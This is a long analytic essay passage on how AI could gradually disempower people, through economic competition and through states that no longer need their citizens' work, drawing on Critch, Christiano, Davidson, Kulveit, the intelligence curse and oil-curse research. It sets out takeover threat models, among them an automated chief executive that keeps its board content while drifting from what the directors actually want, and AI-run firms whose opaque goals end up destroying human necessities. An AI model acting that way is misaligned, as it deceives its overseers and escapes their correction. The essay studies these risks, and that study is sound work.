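Trading firms handed individual decisions to computer programs long before language models existed. Their staff choose a strategy, test it on past prices and set limits, such as how many shares the program may hold and how much it may lose in a day. The program then sends and cancels orders within thousandths of a second or less. If a trader had to approve each order, the price would change before the order went out. Competition therefore rules out approving each order in this kind of trading, and few people at such firms could trade by hand at close to the same volume.

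Limits on automated trading can fail as quickly as the trading happens. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at Knight Capital, an American trading firm, sent large numbers of unintended orders and lost the firm more than $440 million in about 45 minutes. Outside investors rescued Knight, and it merged with a competitor the following year. Having a person check every order would have prevented the loss but made the business unworkable. The industry kept trading automatically, because the remedy for such errors is better limits and a faster way to stop the program.

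This history fits the critic's view of the two-team model reasonably well. The firms' owners still choose how much to risk, and they keep the profits. But trading is unusually easy to delegate, because a firm can measure success in money and write its limits as numbers. A hospital that wants its AI system to treat patients fairly can't set such precise limits, and may not find out for years that the system has failed.

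### Where human judgment still pays

Firms keep human judgment if someone makes it profitable. In the lending example, when each error costs the lender $150, full human review could compete with no review if customers paid just 80 cents more per application. If a court made the lender compensate applicants for their full $1,000 loss, checking every application would become the cheapest option. Laws can also require review.

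Insurers could solve the problem of rare disasters. A single lender may see none for years, but an insurer covering 100 such lenders would see about 20 a year if none of them reviewed decisions. It would have to charge each lender about $10 million a year. If a lender's reviewers caught four out of five of these disasters, its fair premium would drop to $2 million, so it would save $8 million by spending $4 million on review. The careful lender would then have lower costs than its rival from the start, not just after the rival's disaster. This works only if insurers have enough data to estimate the risk, which they may lack for a new AI system.

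Owners also have a selfish reason to keep some control. The critic in the online discussion argued that shareholders and directors want to keep their power and will vote against arrangements that remove it. That could well keep owners in charge of an organisation's goals, but it gives them no reason to preserve the loan officer's judgment, and it doesn't help an owner who can't tell which technical decisions affect those goals.

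Customers and courts that demand human approval may also get less scrutiny than they expect. A lender can satisfy the demand by employing people who just click "approve", much as the software company's reviewers approved about half of all pull requests without comment. An insurer could test for this by planting known errors among the decisions and counting how many the reviewers catch.

Reviewers can catch errors largely because they, or the people who trained them, once made such decisions themselves. If a later generation that has only ever approved an AI system's choices catches four errors in ten instead of eight, full review pays for itself only when an error costs more than $500, twice the earlier threshold. The lender would then save money by no longer checking many decisions that were once worth checking.

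## Whether aligned AI would stop the process

The lender's AI system always decided applications as instructed, and the better it did so, the less reason the lender had to pay people to check its decisions. Alignment with the lender's instructions therefore did not protect the reviewers' jobs or skills. But an AI system could be aligned with more than its owner's instructions, and some researchers think that good enough alignment would keep people in control.

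### What the AI is aligned with

If Hammer Co.'s chief executive asks for cheaper hammers, an AI system aligned with the owner's instructions provides them. This kind of alignment speeds up replacement because it reduces the need to supervise AI, which helps keep people in work.

A system could also be aligned with its owner's considered interests, meaning what the owner would want after thinking through the relevant facts. It would take into account that the chief executive likes the staff, and would point out that the chief executive's own job is next after the managers and accountants have gone. It might find a cheap way to keep some people. But if keeping everyone would bankrupt the company, a chief executive who has thought it through will still replace staff. The main difference is that this system would try to keep its owner in control and able to change course.

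An AI system aligned with the interests of people generally might still make all the hammers, if the former workers had another income and preferred the free time. It would not leave them without an income, or without a say in decisions if they valued one. But it would be hard to get firms to use such a system, because a firm whose AI refuses to lay people off has higher costs than a rival whose AI serves only the owner. A firm would choose it only if the law required it or rivals did the same. People's interests also conflict. Hammer Co.'s customers want cheap hammers and its workers want jobs, so somebody would have to decide how the system weighs those interests.

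In a comment on the researcher Tom Davidson's essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit clarified that he thinks people could lose power even if AI does what its developer "wants and approves" and handles conflicts between those wants tolerably well. He accepts that alignment would solve the problem if it meant carrying out what humanity as a whole would want on reflection. So the dispute is about AI that serves particular owners or institutions.

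### The production web

Critch published his story of the production web in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* in March 2021. The story begins with technology companies that sell "management assistants". The software reads a company's accounts, workflows and messages, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find that it can direct their staff without them and even settle disputes between colleagues. Companies that don't use it fall behind, so it spreads through nearly every industry and replaces some chief executives.

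The most automated companies negotiate faster than other companies and begin to trade with one another. Some supply materials, land, construction or electricity, and others have robots that can use these to build almost anything. Together they can keep running without outside input. One company develops software that does engineers' work, including upgrading the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have replaced all their workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

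At this point people are doing well, because goods are plentiful and very cheap. But human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to digital currencies and leave no paper trail for auditors. Even board members can't tell whether the companies still serve people or merely appease them. The courts can do little, because competition law is based on harm to consumers, and consumers are benefiting from low prices. By the time everyone agrees that the companies threaten human survival, people depend on them for basic needs and their facilities are well defended. The companies gradually use up or destroy farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until people can no longer survive.

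In one of Critch's variations on the story, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate too, and regulators demand detailed reports on how each company's goals will benefit society. But countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom, so stricter countries relax their rules or lose importance.

He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, one that tends towards the same outcome whichever people, companies or machines carry out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people lead at different times, and anyone who wanders off soon rejoins the others. If you want to stop one friend from going, persuading the whole group to go somewhere else may be easier than persuading that friend alone.

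Competitive pressure keeps the production web on course in a similar way. If one company keeps its human managers, faster rivals take its customers and the process continues without it. Critch concludes that aligning or closing down particular companies won't be enough, and that people must also reduce the pressure. He makes the same point about states with two stories of sudden war. In one, a faulty warning system retaliates automatically against an attack that never happened. In the other, officers decide whether to retaliate, but the system gives them false information and they have orders to retaliate. Both stories end in catastrophe because each country relies on the threat of annihilation to deter the other.

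A reviewer who admired the post thought it relied too heavily on the assumption that markets are efficient. Large companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers can turn against automation. Both would slow the process, and could stop it if enough customers kept paying for the slower way of working.

### What happens to the shareholders

The companies in the production web have owners, and Critch's story doesn't explain why the owners end up with nothing. Paul Christiano raised this objection in the comments on the post. He wrote that an aligned company would also automate fully, trade with the other companies and produce as efficiently as possible, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. Competition can explain why companies produce and invest so much, but not what happens to the profits. If food and oxygen ran short, aligned AI systems would work as hard to secure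 them as they did to build factories.

Critch answered by describing how a board might stop overseeing its company. At first the directors meet the automated chief executive regularly and correct its decisions. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the system to act without them. The system may warn that its decisions will then match the directors' wishes less closely, but they tell it to go ahead. Every board wishes the others would stop delegating like this, but the boards fail to reach an agreement, which antitrust law makes harder.

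The automated chief executive follows instructions at every step, but Christiano called it badly misaligned because it keeps the board happy from day to day while drifting away from what the directors really want. He was judging it by a standard close to the directors' considered interests. By that standard, an aligned system that knows its actions will lead to its owners' deaths would not continue just because nobody is checking.

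Critch also objected to treating alignment as all or nothing. He pointed out that 1 multiplied by itself a million times is still 1, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero. If each of a million decisions preserved 99.99% of what people care about, almost nothing would be left at the end. This assumes that the losses compound and nobody reverses them. Another participant suggested that the disagreement depended on how much work the board's check-ins took. A system that a few people could correct in a couple of days would be only slightly misaligned, while one that took a large part of its original training effort to correct would have been badly misaligned from the start.

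Easy check-ins seem unlikely to ruin a company. Even a company that shut down completely for two days a year would lose less than 1% of its output, and it could probably keep running during the meetings. Critch's answer is more convincing if the directors need to understand thousands of fast decisions, because they might then have to slow the company down all year.

Another participant doubted that companies serve their shareholders even now. A company can raise its share price by polluting the town where a shareholder lives, by exploiting customers who also own shares, or by destroying a competitor in which its shareholders have invested. So an AI system that maximised a company's share price could harm its shareholders.

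Christiano's objection still seems right about the story's ending. Companies that faithfully served their owners' considered interests wouldn't use up the oxygen those owners breathe. Critch's story describes the companies' true objectives as opaque products of their training, which is a description of misaligned AI. But companies aligned with their owners would protect shareholders, and workers who own few shares could lose their income and influence long before oxygen ran short.

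### Honest advice when nobody can afford to act alone

Christiano also asked why an aligned chief executive wouldn't just tell the board where things were heading. Shulman made a similar point about governments. A few great powers control most of the world's AI and computing industries, and their leaders would learn from honest AI advisers that unrestrained competition was about to kill them too. He expected them to treat this threat as they have treated nuclear war, and more urgently than they treat climate change. He conceded that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. Critch put the chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control until people died out at 10% or more this century.

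Suppose that each of the two firms in the layoff trap has a perfectly truthful adviser. Each firm is better off by 5 if it automates, whatever the other does, but each loses 20 if both automate. Both advisers explain that the firms are heading for this loss, and that a firm that holds back alone will lose 25. An owner who understands this and cares only about profit will still automate, so the advice helps only if it leads the firms to agree to hold back.

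If the same choice comes up every year, each firm can promise to hold back for as long as the other does. A firm that cheats gains 5 this year and loses 20 in every later year, so cheating pays only if the owner values next year's profit at less than 20% of this year's. With ten firms instead of two, a firm that cheats gains 25 in the first year, and the threshold rises to 56%. Even then, an owner who values each year's profit at 90% of the previous year's would have to hide the automation for at least six years to profit from cheating. Davidson expects the leading AI companies and states to face a repeated choice like this, and thinks there are few enough of them to cooperate.

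Such an agreement fails if cheating once can decide the contest, for instance by giving one army enough of a lead to destroy its rival. It also fails if the parties can't check on each other. To verify that another country's AI will keep a promise, a country might want its own AI system to inspect that AI's code and training data. Davidson suggests the other country would refuse for fear that the inspecting system would pass on what it learned. To rule that out, the other country would have to inspect that system too.

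The parties also have to decide how to divide the gains. If Firm A has 80% of the market and Firm B has 20%, B gains 20 by automating and A loses 40. A could pay B to hold back, and any payment between 20 and 40 would leave both better off. Two loyal advisers would agree that a deal is possible but would argue for opposite ends of the range. A commenter on Davidson's essay thought that people in power might fail to cooperate partly because no split is obviously correct. One of Kulveit's co-authors considers it an open question whether such problems become easier or harder as everyone gets smarter. More sophisticated diplomats might race to commit to a position first, while less sophisticated ones might refuse a complicated power-sharing agreement for fear of eventually losing their power.

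An honest AI system can also offer its owner a gamble. A defender of the redundancy argument imagined a system that offers to build a successor capable enough to keep its owner competitive, but with only a 90% chance of being aligned. An owner who would otherwise go out of business may well accept. After ten such choices, the chance that every successor has been aligned is about 35%, even though the first system was loyal and truthful.

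Some owners might never hear the advice. In Davidson's best attempt to defend the argument assuming alignment is solved, companies stop offering AI that is truthful on certain subjects because its answers make the companies look bad, and customers prefer systems that flatter them. This fits Sharma and colleagues' finding that users gave above-average ratings to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs or decisions. Davidson found the scenario more convincing than he had expected but still thought it unlikely, because AI has to be truthful wherever people can check its answers, and that honesty may carry over to other subjects. The staff of AI companies would also want honest answers for themselves.

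An agreement between owners may not help workers. When the AI in the layoff trap costs 10 instead of 70, both firms gain 40 by automating, so an aligned adviser would tell both owners to go ahead.

### Handing decisions to wiser systems

Davidson doubts that it would be bad if people did stop making most decisions. He says people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI might be much better. He compares keeping humans in charge of important decisions once such AI exists to leaving those decisions to a ten-year-old, and says it could be a grave mistake not to hand over. He cares whether the decisions are good for people and what they would have wanted. On this view, handing over can increase people's effective control, much as a patient gains control over an illness by letting a surgeon operate.

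In another discussion of Kulveit and colleagues' paper, a researcher made a similar case for "corrigible" AI, meaning AI that acts as an extension of its user. He compared it to prosthetic legs rather than a sedan chair that other people carry, because someone with prosthetic legs still chooses where to go. He acknowledged that nobody yet has a technical plan for building such AI.

Davidson makes his case conditional on strong evidence that the AI is aligned. People may struggle to judge that evidence once they have lost the skills to make the decisions themselves. A ten-year-old can't easily tell a good guardian from one who merely seems good, and reviewers who have only ever approved an AI system's choices would be in a similar position.

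It also matters whom the wise system serves. Kulveit argues that if a government's AI is aligned with the state as an institution, officials may end up approving whatever it proposes, leaving no person with real power. If it is aligned with the president personally, a republic becomes a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist. Davidson replies that officials would foresee the problem and adjust the system's goals. He also asks why an AI aligned with the state wouldn't pursue the state's formal goals, such as protecting its people.

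That reply is fair where the goals are clear and somebody has the authority to change them. But a state's formal goals often conflict, and an AI system that balances national security against citizens' privacy has to take a position that no law spells out. Davidson's case is strongest for AI that serves people generally. But Hammer Co.'s owner could hand every decision to a wise and loyal system that might serve the owner much better while the workers still lost their jobs.

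### Whether all people or only most people lose power

Davidson accepts that wages will disappear, but not that people as a whole will become poor or powerless. If AI systems earn no wages, all income still goes to people, though only to the small fraction who own capital. Even if AI systems did earn wages, competition between copies could push their pay down to the cost of running them, leaving them nothing to save. A commenter objected that some AI systems, like some companies, would earn more than they cost and invest the difference. Davidson agreed that wages wouldn't fall all the way to running costs, but expected them to come close. He also sees no competitive reason to let AI systems own property, because a person can compete just as well by telling an AI system to make as much money as possible without supervision.

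The presidents of the United States and China and the heads of the leading AI companies would therefore be very hard to dislodge. Davidson says that only dozens of people control these organisations, and that each has access to truthful AI and a strong interest in staying in charge. He suggests that, at worst, they could shelter in a bunker while their AI systems competed, then take control of the resources afterwards. He guesses that a future in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He calls his essay rough notes, and the figure is a personal judgement.

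Kulveit replied that the person nominally in charge of a large organisation often serves it more than directs it. Britain's tax authority still bears the king's name, and its predecessors collected customs for the crown from about the 13th century. Medieval kings had a lot of say over these taxes and could spend the revenue, but today's king has almost no control over either.

Another commenter pointed out that the kings lost this power through open conflict rather than gradually. Charles I fought Parliament and was executed, James II defied it and was overthrown, and the French beheaded Louis XVI. Later British monarchs, knowing these examples, gave up their remaining powers peacefully. The commenter thought this looked more like a violent AI takeover than gradual disempowerment. The history does suggest that rulers fight to keep real power, but also that they can lose to rivals with better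 support. Aligned AI would give any such rivals obedient and capable help.

A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* argued that rule by a few people would be a problem but not an existential threat in itself. This standard requires only that some people still control the future, whatever happens to everyone else. Humanity could therefore technically fulfil its potential even if one billionaire killed nearly everyone outside his camp, as long as the AI systems obeyed him.

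### Monkeys with loyal advocates

Kulveit's co-author used an analogy to explain why loyal AI representatives might not save people. Monkeys live in a large, valuable forest next to a city where humans make all the important decisions. Some have human advocates who sincerely represent them, but other people, companies and officials pursue their own growth and security. The advocates see what is happening, but they can't always make money as well as people without such clients, and they become a small and fairly powerless group. Companies bid for the forest and the government taxes it. Even monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then rent bankrupts them.

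Whether this would happen depends on what the monkeys own. Suppose the forest is worth 5,000 and could be rented out for 250 a year, and the government charges a yearly tax of 2% of its value, or 100. Monkeys who simply live there have no money for the tax and must sell. A competent advocate would rent out 40% of the forest and pay the tax from the rent. If the forest's value and rent both rise tenfold, renting out 40% is still enough. So a good advocate can save most of an owner's forest unless the tax comes close to the full rent or somebody takes the land by force. An equally loyal advocate can do much less for a monkey with no forest. The advocate can warn that the rent will go up, but the monkey has no land to rent out.

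People also start in a stronger position than the monkeys, because they own the companies and make the laws. When a commenter compared people to monkeys, Davidson replied that an AI economy would serve human customers, whereas no part of the human economy exists to provide monkeys with goods and services. That protects people who have money to spend, but it does much less for people whose only income used to be their wages.

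### Selection for growth

Competition could also change what the people in charge want, or which people are in charge. Hendrycks made an evolutionary argument for this in 2023. Natural selection requires that individuals differ, pass on their traits, and leave different numbers of successors. AI systems can meet these conditions because developers build many versions, copy and modify the ones that succeed, and drop the rest. If a slightly less scrupulous version helps its firm grow faster, more firms will use it, and developers will base later versions on it. Over many generations, the systems that spread would be those that put growth first, even if the first systems were aligned.

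Selection could also act on owners whose AI systems obey them perfectly. Critch argued that those who seek only to acquire more resources tend to win against those who want something else, such as good relationships between parents and children. An owner who spends profits on a town's schools has less to reinvest than a rival who doesn't.

Christiano thought this would happen very slowly. He imagined an economy that grows 10,000-fold while people save 99% of their income on average, and asked what would happen to someone who saved only 95%. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income saved, a person who saves a fraction *s* keeps

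10,000^(*s*/0.99 − 1)

of their original share of the world's wealth. The table applies this to three savers.

| Fraction of income saved | Original share kept | Final wealth compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 69% | 6,900 times |
| 80% | 17% | 1,700 times |
| 50% | 1% | 105 times |

Christiano was more pessimistic than this simple model, estimating that someone who saved 95% would lose about half of their share. Someone who saves only half becomes about 100 times richer but loses almost all of their relative influence. Whether they can still live well depends on the price of what they need. If the price of land rose 1,000-fold, they could buy less of it than before.

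Critch replied that the early advantage could be larger and could go unnoticed. He described two cultures that both want to preserve human values. In one, a group that puts efficiency first emerges, and its automated companies make the whole culture more productive. The other culture feels threatened and lets a similar group develop. Each change is too small to make the leaders negotiate. Over time, both groups come to dominate their cultures, even though their AI systems obey them throughout.

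Christiano asked why this group would outcompete people who invest just as much but intend to use their wealth for human flourishing later. Critch answered that cultures seeking influence would often find it easiest to copy the efficient group or invest in it. Christiano noted that this answer assumes the group already has an advantage and doesn't explain where that advantage comes from.

A better explanation might be that supporting people is expensive at first. One critic of the redundancy argument estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output. In the savings model, a country that spent 1% of its income on this and invested the rest would, after 10,000-fold growth, keep 91% of its share against a rival that invested everything. But others in that discussion pointed out that maintaining current living standards takes most of today's output. Once output has grown 100-fold,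 the same standard of living would cost about 1% of it. Selection against looking after people would therefore be strongest early on, while their needs take up a large part of the economy. It would be stronger still in a war, where a country that falls slightly behind may not survive long enough for its people to become cheap to support.

### How much alignment would have to do

The claim that even perfect alignment wouldn't help is too strong. If every important firm and state used AI that served people generally, those systems would share a goal and have no reason to race, and they wouldn't leave people without an income or a say. Even AI aligned only with its owners' considered interests would make it hard for all of humanity to lose power, because some owners would learn what was happening and have the means to resist. The remaining routes to that outcome require failed agreements, repeated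 gambles on less reliable successor systems, or intense selection for growth. These are all possible, but nobody has yet shown that any is likely.

The weaker claim that aligning AI with individual owners isn't enough still holds. Kulveit and colleagues themselves say that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is insufficient. When automation hurts the owners too, as in the layoff trap, they need an agreement, which loyal AI can help them negotiate but can't guarantee. When automation benefits the owners, loyal AI helps them replace people sooner. Workers could have loyal AI too, but it would have little to bargain with once employers no longer needed the workers.

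## What happens when states no longer need their citizens' work

Workers whom no employer needs could still vote to tax the owners of AI and live on the proceeds. Whether this would last depends on why governments listen to voters. If governments listen mainly because they need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in armies, people could lose their political power soon after they lose their jobs, even if the constitution still guarantees them the vote.

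### What states get from people

Kulveit and colleagues describe the implicit influence that citizens have because governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. They draw on the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued in 1990 that this need made states more responsive to their citizens. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law under autocratic governments, which helped both become democracies after two generations.

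Tax revenue gives governments a financial reason to educate their citizens. Suppose a government spends $100,000 on a child's education, which raises the child's lifetime earnings by $500,000, and collects 30% of the increase in tax. Ignoring interest, it gets back $150,000 and gains $50,000. If AI does most work and education adds only $100,000 to earnings, the government gets back $30,000 and loses $70,000. Voters may still insist on schools, and ministers may believe in them, but the finance ministry no longer has a financial reason to pay for them.

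A strike would have less effect on government revenue as well as on output. If taxes on work bring in 80% of a government's revenue, a strike by a quarter of all workers costs it 20% of its revenue. If AI companies pay most of the tax and taxes on work bring in only 8%, the same strike costs it 2%.

Rulers also need soldiers and police, who come from the population and can refuse to fire on it. In February 1917 the Petrograd garrison joined the crowds it had orders to suppress, and the tsar fell within days. Autonomous weapons that reliably obey their operator would not change sides. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI surveillance could let a government detect and stop unrest before it becomes dangerous.

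New weapons have shifted power between rulers and ruled before. In The Intelligence Curse, a 2025 essay series, Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine take an example from the 2024 paper *Anarchy as Architect*. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite of chariot warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated the battlefield. Iron later made it possible to arm much of the population. Power spread more widely, and economic inequality fell. Drones could similarly spread power if they were cheap and anyone could build them, or concentrate it if they depended on scarce chips and huge factories.

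Officials give people a third kind of influence because they interpret laws and can delay an order, leak it or resign. Kulveit and colleagues point out that well-controlled AI systems would not take bribes, build up their own power bases or defy the government out of conviction. Citizens would benefit from less bribery but might one day regret losing officials who would defy the government. AI could also draft laws too complicated for people to understand without its help, which would leave politicians with little more than formal authority over legislation.

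A government could stop depending on people in some of these ways long before others. It might get most of its revenue from AI companies while still relying on human police, or automate its army while still relying on taxes on wages.

### The intelligence curse

A rentier state gets most of its income from a resource, usually oil, rather than from taxing its citizens' work. Drago and Laine compare such states with future governments that get most of their revenue from AI. They expect states and companies that live on AI income to lose their reason to invest in people, and they call this the intelligence curse.

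In Drago and Laine's account, companies replace workers with AI, so wages disappear, along with the taxes on them. The state turns to taxing companies that make or use AI, and these companies need chips, electricity and data centres far more than they need schools. Spending on people brings the state no return, so a state that does it anyway could fall behind rivals that put everything into AI. People without money then find it hard to make demands. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always prefer human teachers by saying that parents may well do so, but nobody with money will have a reason to fund the schools.

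They expect this curse to be stronger than the one oil brings. An oil state still needs people to run its army and ministries, but AI could replace those people too. Oil also runs out or loses its market, which gives oil states a reason to invest in other industries and in the people who work in them. AI keeps improving, so a state that depends on it for income would have less reason to diversify. In an earlier version of the argument, which he has since replaced, Drago expected the outcome to be fixed within one to five years of AI becoming better and cheaper than people at most economic activity, though he gave no calculation for this.

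The Intelligence Curse suggests watching where governments get their money as a warning sign. In 2022 corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, while Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. The sign could mislead, because a government that taxed AI companies heavily to support everyone else would also get a large share of its revenue from companies, and its citizens might be doing very well.

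Drago and Laine's choice of the Democratic Republic of Congo as an example is also weak. They note that the country has more than $24 trillion of untapped minerals while nearly three-quarters of its people live on less than $2.15 a day. But untapped minerals bring in no revenue, and the World Bank, in the passage they quote, blames war, upheaval and authoritarian rule. Their comparison of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, taken from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, is much better. From 1995 to 2014 both countries earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources, and a single autocrat had ruled each of them since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per 1,000 in 2010, and most people remained in abject poverty. So rulers who don't need their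 people's taxes may neglect them or look after them, and the theory has to explain why some do one and some the other.

### What oil has done to democracy

Political scientists have tested the link between oil and democracy for 25 years. In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) used data on 113 states from 1971 to 1997 to test whether a state's fuel exports, as a share of its GDP, predicted its score five years later on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. He controlled for the state's earlier score, income, Muslim population and OECD membership. A state as reliant on oil exports as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait was in 1995 scored about 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of food and other crops did not. This fits the theory, because farming employs many people and brings the state little money directly.

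Ross's model also implies that oil does the most harm in poor countries. He considered a country of 20 million people that discovers oil worth $10 billion a year, or $500 per person. If its income per person was $800 before the discovery, it loses 0.93 points in five years. If its income was $8,000, it loses only 0.16. Ross saw no effect from large discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States.

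Ross's evidence on why oil has this effect is less clear. According to the rentier theory, governments with oil money tax people less, and people who pay little tax demand less say in government. When Ross added the share of revenue from personal and corporate taxes to his model, the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17%. Adding government spending reduced it by 7%, and adding military spending by 6%. These tests, which he calls crude, leave most of the effect unexplained. The link between taxes and democracy also disappeared when he allowed two or three years for taxes to have an influence.

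A bigger problem is that Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing each country with its own past, a method called fixed effects. Ross reported in a footnote that oil no longer had a significant effect when he did this. Haber and Menaldo made the same criticism of the whole field in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They collected data going back to 1800, compared countries with their own past, and found no systematic sign that oil or minerals held back democracy. They judged that only eight of the 53 countries that relied on resources might have suffered from the curse.

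Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reran the analysis on Haber and Menaldo's data. They pointed out that no country produced even $100 of oil per person before 1918, and that only four did in 1949. Until the 1970s, large foreign companies kept most of the profits from developing countries' oil. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts on the companies. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to change around 1980, they found none before then and a strong one afterwards, even when they compared countries with their own past. From 1940 to 1980, oil producers and other countries became democratic at almost the same rate. After 1980, the other countries did so more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person.

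They also found a mistake in how Haber and Menaldo read the histories of the 53 countries. Most of these countries had become more democratic over time, but countries without oil had made much more progress over the same period, so the trend wasn't evidence against a curse.

Most later work, though not all, agrees with Andersen and Ross. Lall filled gaps in the data with statistical estimates and reached the same conclusion. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, pooled the results of earlier studies and found that oil tends to go with less democracy, but that the link varies a good deal between regions and institutions. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-term effect.

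The results are easier to reconcile if oil mainly helps existing rulers stay in power. *Resource discoveries and the political survival of dictators* (2024) finds that a large oil or gas discovery reduces an autocrat's risk of losing power by 30% to 50%. Established democracies seem to fare much better. In *Oil discoveries and democracy*, Masi and Ricciuti compared each of 12 countries that had very large discoveries with a weighted mix of similar countries that had none. Most of the 12 became less democratic in the long run, but those that were already highly democratic did not. Twelve countries are too few to settle the matter, but a more recent case points the same way. In *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll conclude that Guyana's huge oil discoveries have not transformed its politics as the resource curse would predict.

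If AI income worked like oil income, then, it would help autocrats stay in power and do much less damage in rich, established democracies. But the comparison is imperfect. First, the oil curse appeared only after governments took the profits from private companies, and so far private companies collect the profits from AI. A government that taxes them might come to depend on a handful of companies instead of its citizens, which isn't quite what happened in the oil states. Second, the governments in these studies needed less of their citizens' money but still needed human soldiers, officials and workers, so the studies can't show what happens when a government doesn't need its citizens for anything.

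### Norway and the Gulf monarchies

Norway is the usual example of a country that avoided the curse. The government has invested its oil income in a fund that was worth over $1.7 trillion when Drago and Laine wrote, or more than $300,000 per person. Norway remains a democracy, and its people are among the richest and healthiest in the world. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden, whom Drago and Laine quote, doubts that other countries could easily copy Norway. It had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, and it already had honest officials, working courts and a critical press when it found oil.

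Drago and Laine conclude that few countries can follow Norway's path, since few are as well governed. Yet the United States, where many of the leading AI companies are based, had a constitution and competitive elections long before AI, as did most other rich countries. A stronger reason for caution about Norway's example is that about 70% of the state's revenue comes from sources other than oil. Norwegians still do the country's work, pay income tax and serve in its army. Norway shows that a democracy can manage a large income its citizens didn't earn, but the Norwegian state has always needed their work.

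The Gulf monarchies have gone further towards that condition. Ross notes that oil sales have at times provided more than half of government revenue in Saudi Arabia, Kuwait, Qatar, Oman, Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates. Many of their citizens have secure government jobs, free health care and cheap energy, but little say in how their countries are run. Saudi Arabia has no elected national parliament, and the emir of Kuwait suspended his country's in 2024.

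This looks a lot like relative disempowerment, in which people live well but have little influence. It has also lasted for decades, which counts against the prediction that rulers who don't need their people's work will let them go hungry. Eibl and Hertog expect rulers with oil money to keep it for a small circle unless a credible threat of revolt makes them share it. They find that such threats explain generous welfare in most of the Gulf monarchies, particularly Oman.

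Drago and Laine doubt that this protection would survive advanced AI. A ruler who has bought off the population can go back to repression later, and surveillance and armed drones could remove the threat that made sharing worthwhile. The argument is plausible, although a payment that costs 1% of a much larger economy might be cheaper and safer than repression. Even a secure ruler might go on paying out of habit, religion or pride, but people would then depend on the character of that ruler and every successor.

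The Gulf also casts doubt on the idea that being needed brings influence. In Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, most residents are foreigners. The economy would stop without their work, but they can't vote, and an employer can usually find a replacement abroad. The citizens, whose work matters much less, receive most of the benefits. Slavery is an even harsher example, since plantation owners depended completely on enslaved people but gave them no rights. Being needed gives people power only if they can refuse to work and are hard to replace.

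### What brought the vote

If people owe the vote to their usefulness, states should have extended it when they needed people more. The evidence from conscription is mixed. Prussia conscripted its men from 1814, but until 1918 its voting system gave the votes of the richest taxpayers far more weight than everyone else's. Britain extended the vote to many working men in 1867 and 1884, when its army was all volunteers. But war clearly mattered at times. In 1918, after two years of conscription, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and to many women over 30. The United States lowered its voting age from 21 to 18 in 1971, while it was drafting 18-year-olds for the war in Vietnam.

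Taxation explains parliaments better than it explains universal suffrage. Ross describes historical research on England and France in which kings who wanted more tax had to accept representatives in return. But those representatives spoke mostly for people with property, who paid the taxes. The bargain also seems to depend on time and place. John Waterbury found little evidence that taxes in the Middle East had led people to demand an account of how governments spent them. Heavy taxes caused revolts there, but not democracy. In Jordan, by contrast, Laurie Brand linked a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad during the 1980s to stronger demands for representation.

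Many researchers put more weight on the threat of revolt. In 2000 the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued that European elites extended the vote to prevent revolution. Elites could promise to share their wealth, but the poor had no reason to believe that the elites would keep the promise once the danger passed. Extending the vote made the promise credible because it gave the poor a say in later decisions. Toke Aidt and Peter Jensen tested this idea on European history from 1820 to 1938 and found that countries were more likely to extend the vote after revolutionary events elsewhere had made the threat more vivid.

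States may also have provided some schooling out of fear of revolt. Kulveit and colleagues cite the political scientist Agustina Paglayan to support their claim that states educated people because they depended on them. She found that governments in Europe and Latin America often expanded primary education after internal conflicts to teach people who might rebel to obey, which suggests that these states depended on their citizens' obedience.

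If states respect people's rights mainly because they fear revolt, automating police and armies would endanger those rights more than automating office work. People who lose their jobs can still fill a capital's streets, and soldiers may still refuse to fire on them.

Women's suffrage fits neither account well. Women did much of the work in every economy long before they could vote, so a sudden need for their labour can't explain why New Zealand enfranchised them in 1893 and Switzerland did so nationally only in 1971. Few governments feared an armed uprising by women either. The political scientist Adam Przeworski compared extensions of the vote around the world and concluded that poorer men mostly won it through the threat of unrest, while women more often gained it because parties hoped for their support in elections. Women's movements had campaigned for decades, and politicians who already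 had to compete for votes had a reason to take up their cause.

Groups with little economic leverage have won rights too. Disabled Americans won a broad anti-discrimination law in 1990, although many of them were out of work, partly because of that discrimination. Pensioners no longer work, yet rich democracies spend large sums on them. These groups could persuade other people with moral arguments, and they or their families could vote. A purely economic account leaves out both. But these groups won their rights in countries that still needed most of their citizens, and we don't know how much they relied on allies who could strike, pay taxes or refuse to serve.

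### Whether democracy would outlast the need for people

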